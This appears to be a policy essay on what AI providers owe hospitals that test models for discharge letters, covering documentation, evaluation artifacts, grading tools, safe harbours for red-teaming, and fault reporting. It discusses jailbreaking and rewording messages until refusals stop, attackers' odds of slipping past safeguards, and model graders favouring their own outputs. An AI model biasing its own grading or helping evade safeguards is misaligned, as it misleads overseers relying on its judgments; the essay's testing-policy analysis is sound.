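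Even developers can lose track of which models contributed to their training data. Anthropic found that Claude 4 repeated false statements made up by Claude 3 because Anthropic had accidentally trained it on Claude 3 outputs collected from the web. The makers of OLMo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of Llama's licence, but Hong and colleagues found that Llama had been used several steps earlier in producing the training data.

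A model's ancestry matters to the hospital mainly if the hospital uses a second model to check the letters. Suppose the first model omits the allergy in 1% of the 200 letters a week that should mention one, and the checker misses 5% of those omissions. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about five dangerous letters a year will get past both. If the checker instead misses 60% of the omissions because both models learned the same tendencies from a shared source, about 62 will.

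The hospital could easily overlook this. The checker may do well on letters from which a person has deleted the allergy, because those are not the omissions the first model tends to make. The hospital would have to test the checker on the first model's real omissions, and a test of 600 letters would produce only about six. If the hospital knew that the models were related, it would know to collect more real omissions or choose a different checker.

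Hong and colleagues traced the links but didn't measure their effect on tasks like this one, so it is still unknown how much shared ancestry matters for clinical omissions. Models trained on the same public web are also never fully independent. The hospital doesn't need a map with hundreds of items. A provider can say whether its model learned from the other model's outputs without revealing the rest of its training data.

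### Does anyone need more documents?

Every statement in the documentation should carry a date and the name of the version it describes, because some details change quickly. The report on Claude 4 quotes a promise of at least six months' notice before a model's retirement, but Anthropic now promises 60 days. Anyone who planned a retest around the old promise would run out of time. Documentation of a model snapshot stays useful for longer than documentation of the service around it, such as its filters and notice periods. If the snapshot really stays the same, so do its weaknesses, and the provider only has to add newly found ones to the documentation.

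Another objection is that nobody reads these documents. That is probably true of many system cards in small organisations. Pages of benchmark scores are unlikely to interest people like van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who did not run such benchmarks themselves. Developers can remedy this by putting the known failures on one page, in the developer guide that customers already use.

AI has also made long documents less of an obstacle. Wan and colleagues used an agent built on Claude 4, which is now outdated. On average, it found information that the human team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its work. A hospital could ask a current model to pick out every statement in a system card that might affect discharge letters, then have someone spend an hour checking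 the results. This works only if the provider put the relevant facts in the card.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. Google told the index's researchers that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods, and that disclosures about training data could help people poison that data. These are plausible reasons to withhold such facts, and the hospital can do without nearly all of those facts. Anthropic's report repeats one sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, including quantization. That justification is much less convincing for quantization, because IBM disclosed its number format and an OpenAI manager disclosed o3's in a single line.

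The provider can also leave out any known failure whose description would help attackers get round a safeguard.

Providers may also have a less defensible reason for not disclosing a model's weaknesses. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that results on abilities help sell a model, while results on risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Such incentives don't justify leaving the hospital to discover a weakness while treating a patient.

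A provider therefore owes testers a short, dated document for each version it sells, in addition to anything the EU's documentation form requires. It should list the failures the provider knows about, the important uses and languages it has not tested, the filters and hidden instructions that apply by default, and the number format. It should also give the training cut-off and name any models whose outputs the provider deliberately used in training. The provider already has most of this information, and the hospital could not reconstruct it at a reasonable cost. A full account of the training data would be good practice, but the provider does not owe it to testers of discharge letters.

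## Test materials and testing tools from providers

A provider's documentation describes how its model performed on tests that the hospital has usually never seen. The provider could also share the tests themselves, and several companies offer software for building and running new ones. Either the shared tests or the software could reduce the hospital's work.

### What a score leaves out

A company that tests a model ends up with much more than a score. The reusable products of a test are its evaluation artifacts.

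| Artifact | What it is | What a deployer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions or records in the test, usually with the right answers | See whether they resemble its own work, and put them through its whole application |
| Prompts | The instructions the tester sent with each item | See whether the model had help, such as a reminder to list allergies |
| Settings | Model version, effort level, length limits and number of attempts | Check that the tested configuration matches the one it will use |
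| Code | The software that ran the items and added up the score | Repeat the test when the model changes |
| Grader | The rule, person or model that decided whether an output passed | Find out what counted as a pass, and grade its own letters the same way |
| Individual outputs | The model's answer to each item, with its grade | Regroup the results, or grade them again by a different rule |

Suppose a provider tests its model on 1,000 invented hospital records, and the grader passes any summary that contains at least nine of the ten most important facts. The provider reports that 92% passed. A summary that omits only the penicillin allergy counts as a pass. A hospital that has the grading rule can see that the 92% may include such summaries. If it also has the 1,000 summaries, it can check them for the allergies and calculate how often the model leaves one out.

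### Reweighting a score

Even the right measure can mislead if the provider's mix of cases differs from the hospital's. Suppose 80% of the provider's test records are short, and the model gets 96% of those right. The other 20% are long, and it gets 76% of those right. The headline score is

0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 76% = 92%

At our hospital, 90% of the records are long, so it should expect

0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 76% = 78%

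The model would therefore fail on 22% of the hospital's records, nearly three times the 8% that the headline suggests.

The hospital can do this calculation only if the provider reports separate scores for short and long records. If the hospital knew only the overall score of 92% and the mix of records, the model might have got every short record right and 60% of the long ones, or 90% of the short ones and every long one. The hospital's own figure could then be anywhere from 64% to 99%.

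The new figure is also less certain than the old one. If the provider used 500 records, only 100 of them were long, so the margin of error on the 78% is between seven and eight percentage points either way, compared with about two on the 92%.

The sum also assumes that scores carry over within each group, so that the model does as well on the hospital's long records as on the provider's. It may not, because the provider's long records might be tidy reports of 20,000 tokens, while the hospital's run to 100,000 tokens of abbreviations. The errors on long records may also come from notes that contradict each other, which tend to be more common for patients with long stays. If so, the model will score below 76% wherever contradictions are common. Splitting the results into smaller groups helps up to a point, but five lengths and four languages would leave only 25 of the 500 records in each group.

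The 78% is therefore no substitute for testing real letters. The hospital can still use it to see that long records need most of the clinicians' time, and sometimes to rule out a model before anyone spends 100 hours on it.

### What comes with a score today

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this information reaches the public. Their system collects published scores, links each one to what is known about the test and the run, and shows readers what is missing. They used 52 earlier papers to list what a good report contains, and refined the system through interviews with about a dozen evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

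The system places every score on a path with up to five levels: a family of related tests, a composite that combines several tests, a single benchmark, a split (a subgroup of the benchmark's items) and a metric (the scoring rule). For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, actually refers to accuracy on the advanced items in a version called MATH-500. A hospital needs results for individual splits. With a split for long records, the hospital in the example above would have seen the 76% figure.

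Readers then see four signals about each result: whether an outsider could rerun the test, how fully it is documented, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others. They can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. The system does not award grades.

Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results from 30 organisations. They count results by the combination of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. Every result from tests of agents lacked a description of the agent's plan and limits. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 pieces of information on their list. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, either the developer or an outsider had reported results, but not both. In 180 cases where both had,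 the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

Reporting is probably not as bad as these numbers suggest. One of the basic settings is temperature, which testers can no longer change on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so its absence often means little. The system had a detailed description of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably lacks one, and its low score partly reflects a gap in the system's records. The contrast between developers and outsiders may also arise because some testing software exports its settings automatically and a company's launch announcement doesn't. But a developer presumably has the same settings in its own logs and could publish them with almost no effort.

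The finding about disagreement is less certain. Results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of scores from several organisations, but the share was only 7.2% in a broader count in the same paper. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 100 items, two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by five points.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* has a checklist of what should accompany each headline score: the name and version of the testing software, the settings, the exact split and metric, a link to code that others can run, and a dated source document. The guide treats an undisclosed detail as a claim that the developer deliberately did not make. That is a little harsh on a developer who published the detail somewhere the system didn't search, but it gives companies a reason to put everything in one place.

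### What to share and what to hold back

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's industry ministry. It recommends that evaluators share as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of a test and the setting it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. Readers need to know the uncertainty to compare models. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better.

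ISED also advises evaluators to withhold test items that might end up in training data, methods of defeating a model's safeguards, and dangerous information such as questions about building weapons. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more than the public, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

The main objection to publishing test items is that later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores will then partly measure memory. Evaluators call this contamination. They can mark their files with a "canary string", a distinctive code that helps them detect whether a model was trained on the file, but ISED considers it generally difficult to keep any public material out of training data. Developers can also use published items to write thousands of similar training examples. ISED concludes that evaluators must hold back a large proportion of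 a test to reduce the risk substantially, though experts still disagree about how much.

No company in Wan and colleagues' index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions, so hospitals cannot learn from providers' documents how serious the problem is.

Contamination is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but a provider can still help testers in other ways. It could publish 20 sample records out of 1,000, enough for a hospital to see whether they resemble its own. It could lend private copies to customers who agree not to pass them on, although with 10,000 customers somebody would eventually leak them. It could publish the recipe for generating records and let each hospital make fresh ones with new patients, drugs and dates. Or a trusted body could keep the records, run them through the hospital's assistant and return only the scores. ISED describes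 impartial third parties as well suited to holding such private test sets. This arrangement would also let a researcher compare assistants at 20 hospitals on identical cases.

Holding back part of a test also reveals contamination. Suppose the provider publishes 300 of 600 records, chosen at random, and a later model gets 97% of the public records right but only 90% of the private ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the hospital should rely on the 90% figure.

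Providers have good reason to withhold their weapons tests, because a list of questions about nerve agents could help somebody make one. That reason doesn't extend to tests of summaries, such as those that use discharge letters, because nobody can do much harm with details about an invented patient who is allergic to penicillin.

A provider that advertises a score for work like the hospital's therefore owes testers a breakdown of that score by the length, language and type of item, along with the model's settings, the grading rule and a few sample items. Only the provider has this information, and it fits on a page. Individual outputs would be more useful, because the hospital could group the results itself. Publishing them is good practice for harmless tests, but a breakdown usually answers the hospital's question, and full outputs can reveal the private test items.

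### The tools on offer

Testing software stores the items, sends them to the model, applies a grader and displays the results. A programmer could write a basic version in a day or two, but good tools save time and keep records.

OpenAI used to offer such a tool, called Evals, inside its developer platform. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and that it would shut the tool down on 30 November. It recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, a testing tool whose code is public.

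Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI as well. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy the company and planned to build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Promptfoo describes itself as part of OpenAI, and its code remains free for anyone to copy and change under the MIT licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting many providers' models. If OpenAI broke that promise, others could continue from the last public version, though they would have to find people to maintain it.

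Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Petri, a testing tool it released in October 2025. In Petri, one model plays a user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, and another grades the conversation. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 starting scenarios and 38 grading scales, and testers pick the model for each role.

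Bloom, also from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps, in which a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might provoke it, plays them out with the model under test, and grades each conversation from 1 to 10. The scenarios are new each time, which helps against contamination, one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting faster ways to generate tests. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a version of Bloom built on Petri.

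Neither tool suits the hospital's main question. Gupta and colleagues write that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether an answer is objectively correct, and whether a letter mentions a recorded allergy is a matter of fact. Bloom would be more useful if the hospital let doctors discuss drafts with the assistant. Testers could then have a simulated doctor insist that a reaction from 2009 isn't worth mentioning, and count how often the assistant removes it from the letter.

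The big cloud companies sell evaluation as a service. Google Cloud's service supports other companies' models in its code library but only Gemini models in its web console. Google charges for the model calls that grading requires and keeps the customer's test data in the customer's own project. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes an agent evaluation service in which testers can supply the right answers and write their own graders as prompts or code. Microsoft's *Grader* documents an agent testing tool that lets testers replace the grading model.

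The best-known independent tool is Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* page explains that a test has three parts: a dataset of items, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. A solver can be a single call to a model or a whole agent. Inspect works with most providers and with models on the tester's own computers, and it keeps a log of every item. The institute also supplies more than 200 ready-made tests with it. Inspect is not entirely separate from Petri, because Petri runs on it, and the institute identifies Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, as a founder of Meridian Labs.

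| Tool | Who controls it | What it can test | Main caution for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, with public code | Many providers' models and local ones | The default grader depends on the customer's accounts |
| Petri and its version of Bloom | Meridian Labs | Many providers' models | Better for behaviour than for facts |
| Google's evaluation service | Google | Many models through code, only Gemini in the console | Grading by a model costs extra |
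| Amazon's evaluation services | Amazon | Models and agents | Amazon can change the built-in graders |
| Microsoft's grading tool | Microsoft | Agents | Grading by a model is the costly option |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Many providers' models and local ones | Needs someone who can program |

### The risks of using a provider's tool

When a provider closes a testing tool, as OpenAI did with Evals, customers may no longer be able to compare new scores directly with old ones. OpenAI (2026) has customers who move to Promptfoo recreate each test by hand. Some scores may differ, and customers should check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a model. A hospital that had graded its March letters in Evals would have to confirm that its new grader agreed with the old one before comparing the March scores with December's.

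The timing made this worse for some customers. OpenAI announced on 14 October that GPT-4.1 would retire in January. A customer who used both GPT-4.1 and Evals had 17 days to adapt its old tests for a replacement model before the tests became read-only. Providers do not owe deployers a testing tool, because good independent ones exist. But a provider that has persuaded customers to keep their tests on its platform owes them enough notice to leave and a usable copy of everything they put there. Six months' notice was reasonable for retiring the tool alone. Customers could also fairly expect a company that owns both tools to convert the tests automatically.

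A grader can also change while the tests stay the same. AWS does not let customers alter the built-in graders in AgentCore and plans to keep improving them. If its score fell from 96% to 94%, the hospital would not know whether the letters had become worse or the grading stricter. It could find out by keeping 50 letters that clinicians have already graded and running them through the grader each month. The hospital would not need to do this if AWS gave each grader a version number, which it could easily do.

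The default settings of testing tools also need attention. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the default grader depends on the customer's account: GPT-5 for OpenAI, a Claude model for Anthropic, and Gemini for Google. A hospital that uses only Claude would have Claude grading Claude's letters unless it changed the setting. GPT-5 is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, so a hospital that never chose a grader may soon have to replace one. Promptfoo also warns that if a grader returns a score without a verdict, any score above zero passes unless the tester has set a threshold, so a letter that earned half marks because it omitted the allergy would pass.

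The simplest protection is for the hospital to keep the tests in plain files that it owns. A spreadsheet with one row per patient, listing the notes to use and the allergies the letter must mention, will work with any of these tools and will still be usable after most of them are discontinued.

### Do models favour their own work?

Companies increasingly use models instead of clinicians as graders, because clinicians are slow and expensive. If a model scores its own letters too highly, a hospital that uses its grades to choose between providers may choose badly.

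Gupta and colleagues tested for this kind of favouritism in 16 models. In a typical task, a model chose among several abstracts for a research paper, all about equally good, with one labelled as its own. Of four Claude models examined more closely, Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least. Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

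This is limited evidence about discharge letters. A letter carries no label, so a grader could favour its own style only if it recognised it, and the experiment did not test that. The researchers work on Anthropic's models, and another Claude model, Opus 4.1, designed the tasks and graded the results. The order of the other three Claude models also shifted depending on how long that grader reasoned. All the models are at least a year old. The experiment does support the easy precaution of never telling a grader which model wrote a letter.

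Even modest favouritism could change a decision. Suppose two models each omit the allergy in 4% of letters, and the grader comes from the first model's family. If the grader misses 30% of the first model's omissions but only 10% of the second's, it will report failure rates of 2.8% and 3.6%. The hospital would pick the first model, wrongly believing that it omits the allergy less often. Testers can check for this by deleting the allergy from 100 letters by each model and counting how many of the omissions the grader misses. A difference as large as 30 against 10 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

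Some services reduce the risk by design. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* requires the grader to be a different model from the one under test. This prevents a model from grading itself, but two models from the same company can still share a style and blind spots. Models that learned from each other's outputs can also share blind spots. These are probably a greater danger than a shared style when the grader has to catch omissions.

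A hospital should therefore choose its grader by how well it agrees with clinicians. Gupta and colleagues did this for Bloom by grading 40 conversations themselves and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean exactly the same ordering), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The comparison favoured Claude somewhat, because the researchers had refined the grading instructions by correcting Claude's mistakes. GPT-5's scores varied more when it graded the same conversation repeatedly. The hospital can run the same comparison on letters its clinicians have already marked.

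A short program can do most of the grading for allergies on the patient's list, and it will grade every provider's letters the same way. The hospital can then reserve the grading model, and the clinicians who check it, for reactions that appear only in the notes.

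## Permission to test and ways to report faults

A hospital with an API key can send a model almost any message, but its contract may prohibit some of them. Providers often forbid the messages that a careful tester most needs to send.

Suppose a hospital adds a chat window where patients can ask about their discharge letters. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits this without a clinician checking each answer if the assistant only explains what a qualified person has already decided and patients know they are talking to an AI. Sooner or later, a patient will write that she wants to die and ask how many of her new tablets would kill her. The hospital needs to know beforehand whether the assistant will refuse to answer and direct her to a crisis line. Its testers write 500 such messages, including some in the voice of a worried relative, and send them all in one afternoon. To Anthropic's monitoring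 software, the hospital now looks like a customer seeking methods of suicide, which Anthropic forbids.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" but forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define unsolicited testing. It could mean probing OpenAI's own safeguards without an invitation, or using OpenAI's models to probe somebody else's product. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes customers responsible for evaluating outputs, so a hospital could argue that OpenAI invited its tests. But the same agreement forbids customers to bypass "safety mitigations". Sending a suicidal message and recording the refusal is clearly evaluation. Rewording the message until the model stops refusing looks more like bypassing, but testers have to try it because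 real patients reword their questions too.

A customer that breaks these restrictions can lose its account. It also loses a protection in OpenAI's agreement, which normally prevents either side from claiming for indirect losses such as lost profits. The agreement also forbids transferring API keys to third parties, so the hospital can't give its key to an outside evaluator.

Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in the material a model reads) "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so a tester at least knows to ask. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that Google's terms also prohibited jailbreaking at the time. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found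 that they still varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

Open-weight models can come with far fewer conditions. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Mistral Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, does not restrict adversarial testing or the publication of results, and nobody can suspend a copy that runs on the hospital's own server. Some other licences are stricter. For example, users of Llama 2, an old Meta model, could lose their licence if they used its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

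The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic don't forbid customers from publishing test results. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires written permission for any public statement about a customer's relationship with the company, so a hospital would arguably need permission to publish a paper on its GPT-based assistant. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that exempts test results. Its limits on training rival models also apply to outputs from evaluations. If the hospital compared letters written by two providers' models and sent OpenAI's, which were better, to the other provider as training examples, it would break the rules.

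### When the provider suspends a tester

Anthropic may limit or suspend an account on suspicion of a violation alone. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. People could hardly have investigated each one at length. Most of the accounts probably belonged to spammers and similar users, and the total doesn't show how many belonged to honest testers. Anthropic does tell customers that a blocked request is not in itself evidence of a violation.

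OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to notify business customers before a suspension, though it may act without notice where necessary. Customers can appeal, but for our hospital even a successful appeal could come too late. If the letter assistant used the same account as the tests, a four-day suspension would stop about 1,100 letters. Managers who knew this might well tell the testers to leave the suicidal patient out of the tests.

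The hospital should therefore describe the test to the provider in advance and get written permission. It can also label the test messages. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announces a dashboard, available since June 2026, that shows blocked requests by end user. Testers who use their own user identifier can therefore see which of their messages the system blocked. A separate account for testing would help protect the letters, but the hospital should tell the provider about it, because Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection.

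### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make this promise in two parts.

Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would not sue researchers under two American laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and the other against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. It would also waive any of its own terms that forbade the research. Under the technical part, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise honest researchers' accounts, have independent reviewers assess research proposals, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at other people's data. The company could not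 be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The paper gives stronger evidence that researchers feared punishment than that companies often punished them. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it keeps most of the details confidential. The one case it describes is that of an artist, also one of the paper's authors, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he accused its image generator of plagiarism. Much of the other evidence comes from informal discussions among colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred. It also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

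A second paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), moved from protecting testers to handling what they find. It proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In the same month, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour for research on security flaws.

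In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. It covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to get round its safeguards. According to HackerOne, a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw the protection afterwards. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) adds that participating companies promise to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work. The article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing.

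Anthropic's policy on HackerOne, as of May 2026, falls short of that standard. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities. The programme covers faults in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic invites people to report safety problems and jailbreaks by email, but a hospital testing how an application answers suicidal patients cannot rely on that promise of legal protection.

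Wan and colleagues' 2025 Transparency Index gave OpenAI, but not Anthropic, the point for disclosing a bug bounty for AI flaws (a scheme that pays people who report them). OpenAI did better than Anthropic on only one other indicator, and it gained no advantage for its safe harbour or its policy on disclosing flaws.

No company can promise immunity from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images even for a test. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and to leave no gap in liability. That seems right, because if a hospital's testers accidentally sent the 500 test conversations to real patients, a promise from OpenAI should not protect the hospital from those patients' claims.

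### Programmes for approved testers

Providers also run programmes that give selected people more freedom, mostly in computer security and biology.

| Programme | What it offers | Who can join | Does it cover the hospital's suicide test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Rewards for reporting hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and abuse of accounts | Researchers who apply | Possibly, case by case |
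| OpenAI's bio bug bounty | Testing of biological safeguards | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | No |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | General models for defensive security work | Approved defenders | No |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Specially trained models for penetration testing and proving that attacks work | Defenders with separate approval | No |
| Anthropic's two verification programmes | Adjusted safeguards for computer security or life sciences | Applicants who meet each programme's criteria | No |
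| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same model as Fable 5.2, without its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply | No |

An ordinary deployer might qualify for some of these. A hospital's security team could plausibly apply to Daybreak Blue to look for weaknesses in the hospital's own software, and a hospital that does biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Neither would help much with testing the chat window patients use, because it would not run on those models or have those safeguards.

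The Safety Bug Bounty comes closest. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from it but may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. A report may earn a reward, but the programme doesn't give the hospital permission to run the test. The hospital has to ask OpenAI for a case-by-case exception or Anthropic for authorisation, with no assurance of a quick answer.

Providers should offer a simpler route. A deployer could register a test by listing the account it will use, the dates, the subject and the number of messages. The provider would leave its filters on but have a person review the account before suspending it. The hospital needs this permission, only the provider can give it, and a short form would be enough to request it. A provider that makes customers responsible for evaluation therefore owes them this permission.

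### Attackers who pose as testers

Longpre and colleagues say their legal safe harbour depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. They are replying to the objection that anyone planning a crime could claim to be a researcher, and that a provider that believed the claim might help the criminal. A company could still sue somebody who broke the rules, and a court could examine the evidence. This answers the objection to the legal promise well, since an attacker gains little from a promise that covers only research that follows the rules.

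The promise not to suspend accounts is riskier because suspension limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a disguised request gets past the safeguards once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker suspended after 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of success, while one who can make 500 attempts has about a 39% chance. Leaving the filters on, as the hospital would, reduces the danger but does not remove it.

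Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and give them traceable API keys, to separate them from impostors. Each body would be responsible for misuse of its keys. They cite the University of Michigan, which has been an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to share control over access could instead offer a transparent appeals process.

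Identity checks confirm who holds an account but not what that person intends, and someone could steal a hospital's key. Limiting what each registration covers contains the damage. The hospital's registration would cover 500 messages about self-harm on named days, so a question about nerve agents would still trigger a suspension. For weapons tests, where one success could be catastrophic, advance approval and close supervision are reasonable. Information about self-harm can also hurt someone, but a known hospital asking for it with every filter on poses a small risk compared with deploying the chat window untested.

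When providers choose the testers, they may prefer friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes. Providers should give reasons when they refuse an applicant and let someone independent review the decision, particularly when the applicant has criticised the company.

### Reporting a fault

Suppose the hospital finds that its letters sometimes omit an allergy when the record contains two allergy lists with different dates. Its testers write an invented record with the same feature, because the hospital should not send the provider a real patient's notes. They run it 100 times, and three letters omit the allergy. They send the provider the invented record, the prompt, the model's name, the settings, the test dates and the results.

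The provider can then run the record itself. If the true omission rate is 3%, 100 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one omission, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At 50 cents a run, this costs $50. The provider can also vary the record to see whether conflicting dates cause problems in other kinds of document, which would matter to banks and law firms too.

Anthropic invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or through a button in its products. It promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but its usage policy sets no such deadline for faulty outputs. Developers should acknowledge reports of faults such as a missing allergy at least as quickly. They should also tell testers whether they reproduced the fault, so testers know whether to look for the cause in their own software.

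### Warning other deployers

Makers of ordinary software have an established way to warn users about security flaws. When someone reports a flaw, the maker typically prepares a fix and then publishes a notice with an identifying number, the affected versions and a severity score. A hospital's technicians, for example, can then check whether they run an affected version and, if so, install the fix.

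Model providers could copy much of this, but a software flaw is usually present in every copy of a version, while a model may fail only occasionally. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of certain hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold may be sensible for deciding rewards, but it would be far too high for warnings, since a model that omits even 1% of allergies puts patients at risk every week.

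Severity is also harder to describe. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, it noted that no agreed scale existed. A scale based on how much dangerous behaviour an attacker can unlock would not fit an omission that happens without an attacker. A notice could instead give the likely harm and the measured failure rate.

Deployers cannot repair the model, and the provider may need months to train a better one. The notice should therefore suggest a workaround, such as copying the allergy list directly into the letter. Whether another application shares the fault depends on its prompt and documents, so the notice should also include the invented record. A second hospital could then run the record through its own assistant the same day.

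OpenAI already publishes short notices of this kind, but they leave out the details testers need most. On 13 March 2026 it announced that it had fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images, that some results might improve, and that customers did not need to do anything. The notice did not give the date the bug began or the kinds of image it affected, so a hospital whose assistant read scanned drug charts could not have used it to decide which old letters to recheck.

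The provider knows which accounts use the affected version, so it can email them all without working out which customers share the fault. It can also publish the notice for people who reach the model through a cloud host or a software supplier. It should confirm a report before sending a warning, and warn only about faults that could cause serious harm, or customers will soon ignore the warnings. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities do not replace these warnings, since a report to a regulator may never reach other customers with the same fault.

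Confidentiality should depend on whether the details would help an attacker. A provider has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret while it prepares a fix. Anthropic asks people who find security vulnerabilities not to tell anyone else until it gives written permission. If that rule applied to the missing allergies, it could prevent one hospital from warning another while patients were at risk, even though the information would be no use to an attacker. A provider should let testers share a fault like that immediately.

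## What the law obliges providers to hand over

Most of the duties discussed so far are moral. The EU has made one of them, documentation, a legal duty for most providers, though many testers have no right to see the documents. In the United States, the rules tend to cover particular kinds of decisions or set out what buyers should ask for.

### Who may have the documents

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, obliges their providers to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

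Because of the word "intend", a hospital that is still choosing a model can ask before it signs a contract. The phrase "providers of AI systems" is more restrictive. It covers an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, so our hospital qualifies if it built the assistant itself. In Groningen, Epic would qualify because it built the tool, but the hospital that used it would not. An academic comparing assistants at 20 hospitals would not qualify either.

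The right therefore belongs to whoever built the application, even if somebody else has to find out whether it works. A hospital that buys an assistant should have the contract require the supplier to request the documents and pass on whatever it is allowed to share.

### What the documents must cover

*Annex XII* of the Act sets the minimum a provider must disclose. The provider must state the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, and its usage policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. It must also give the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to build the model into a system, and the type, origin and preparation of the data used for training and testing.

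Our hospital can use the maximum input size to work out which records its software will have to split. Little else on the list would change the hospital's tests.

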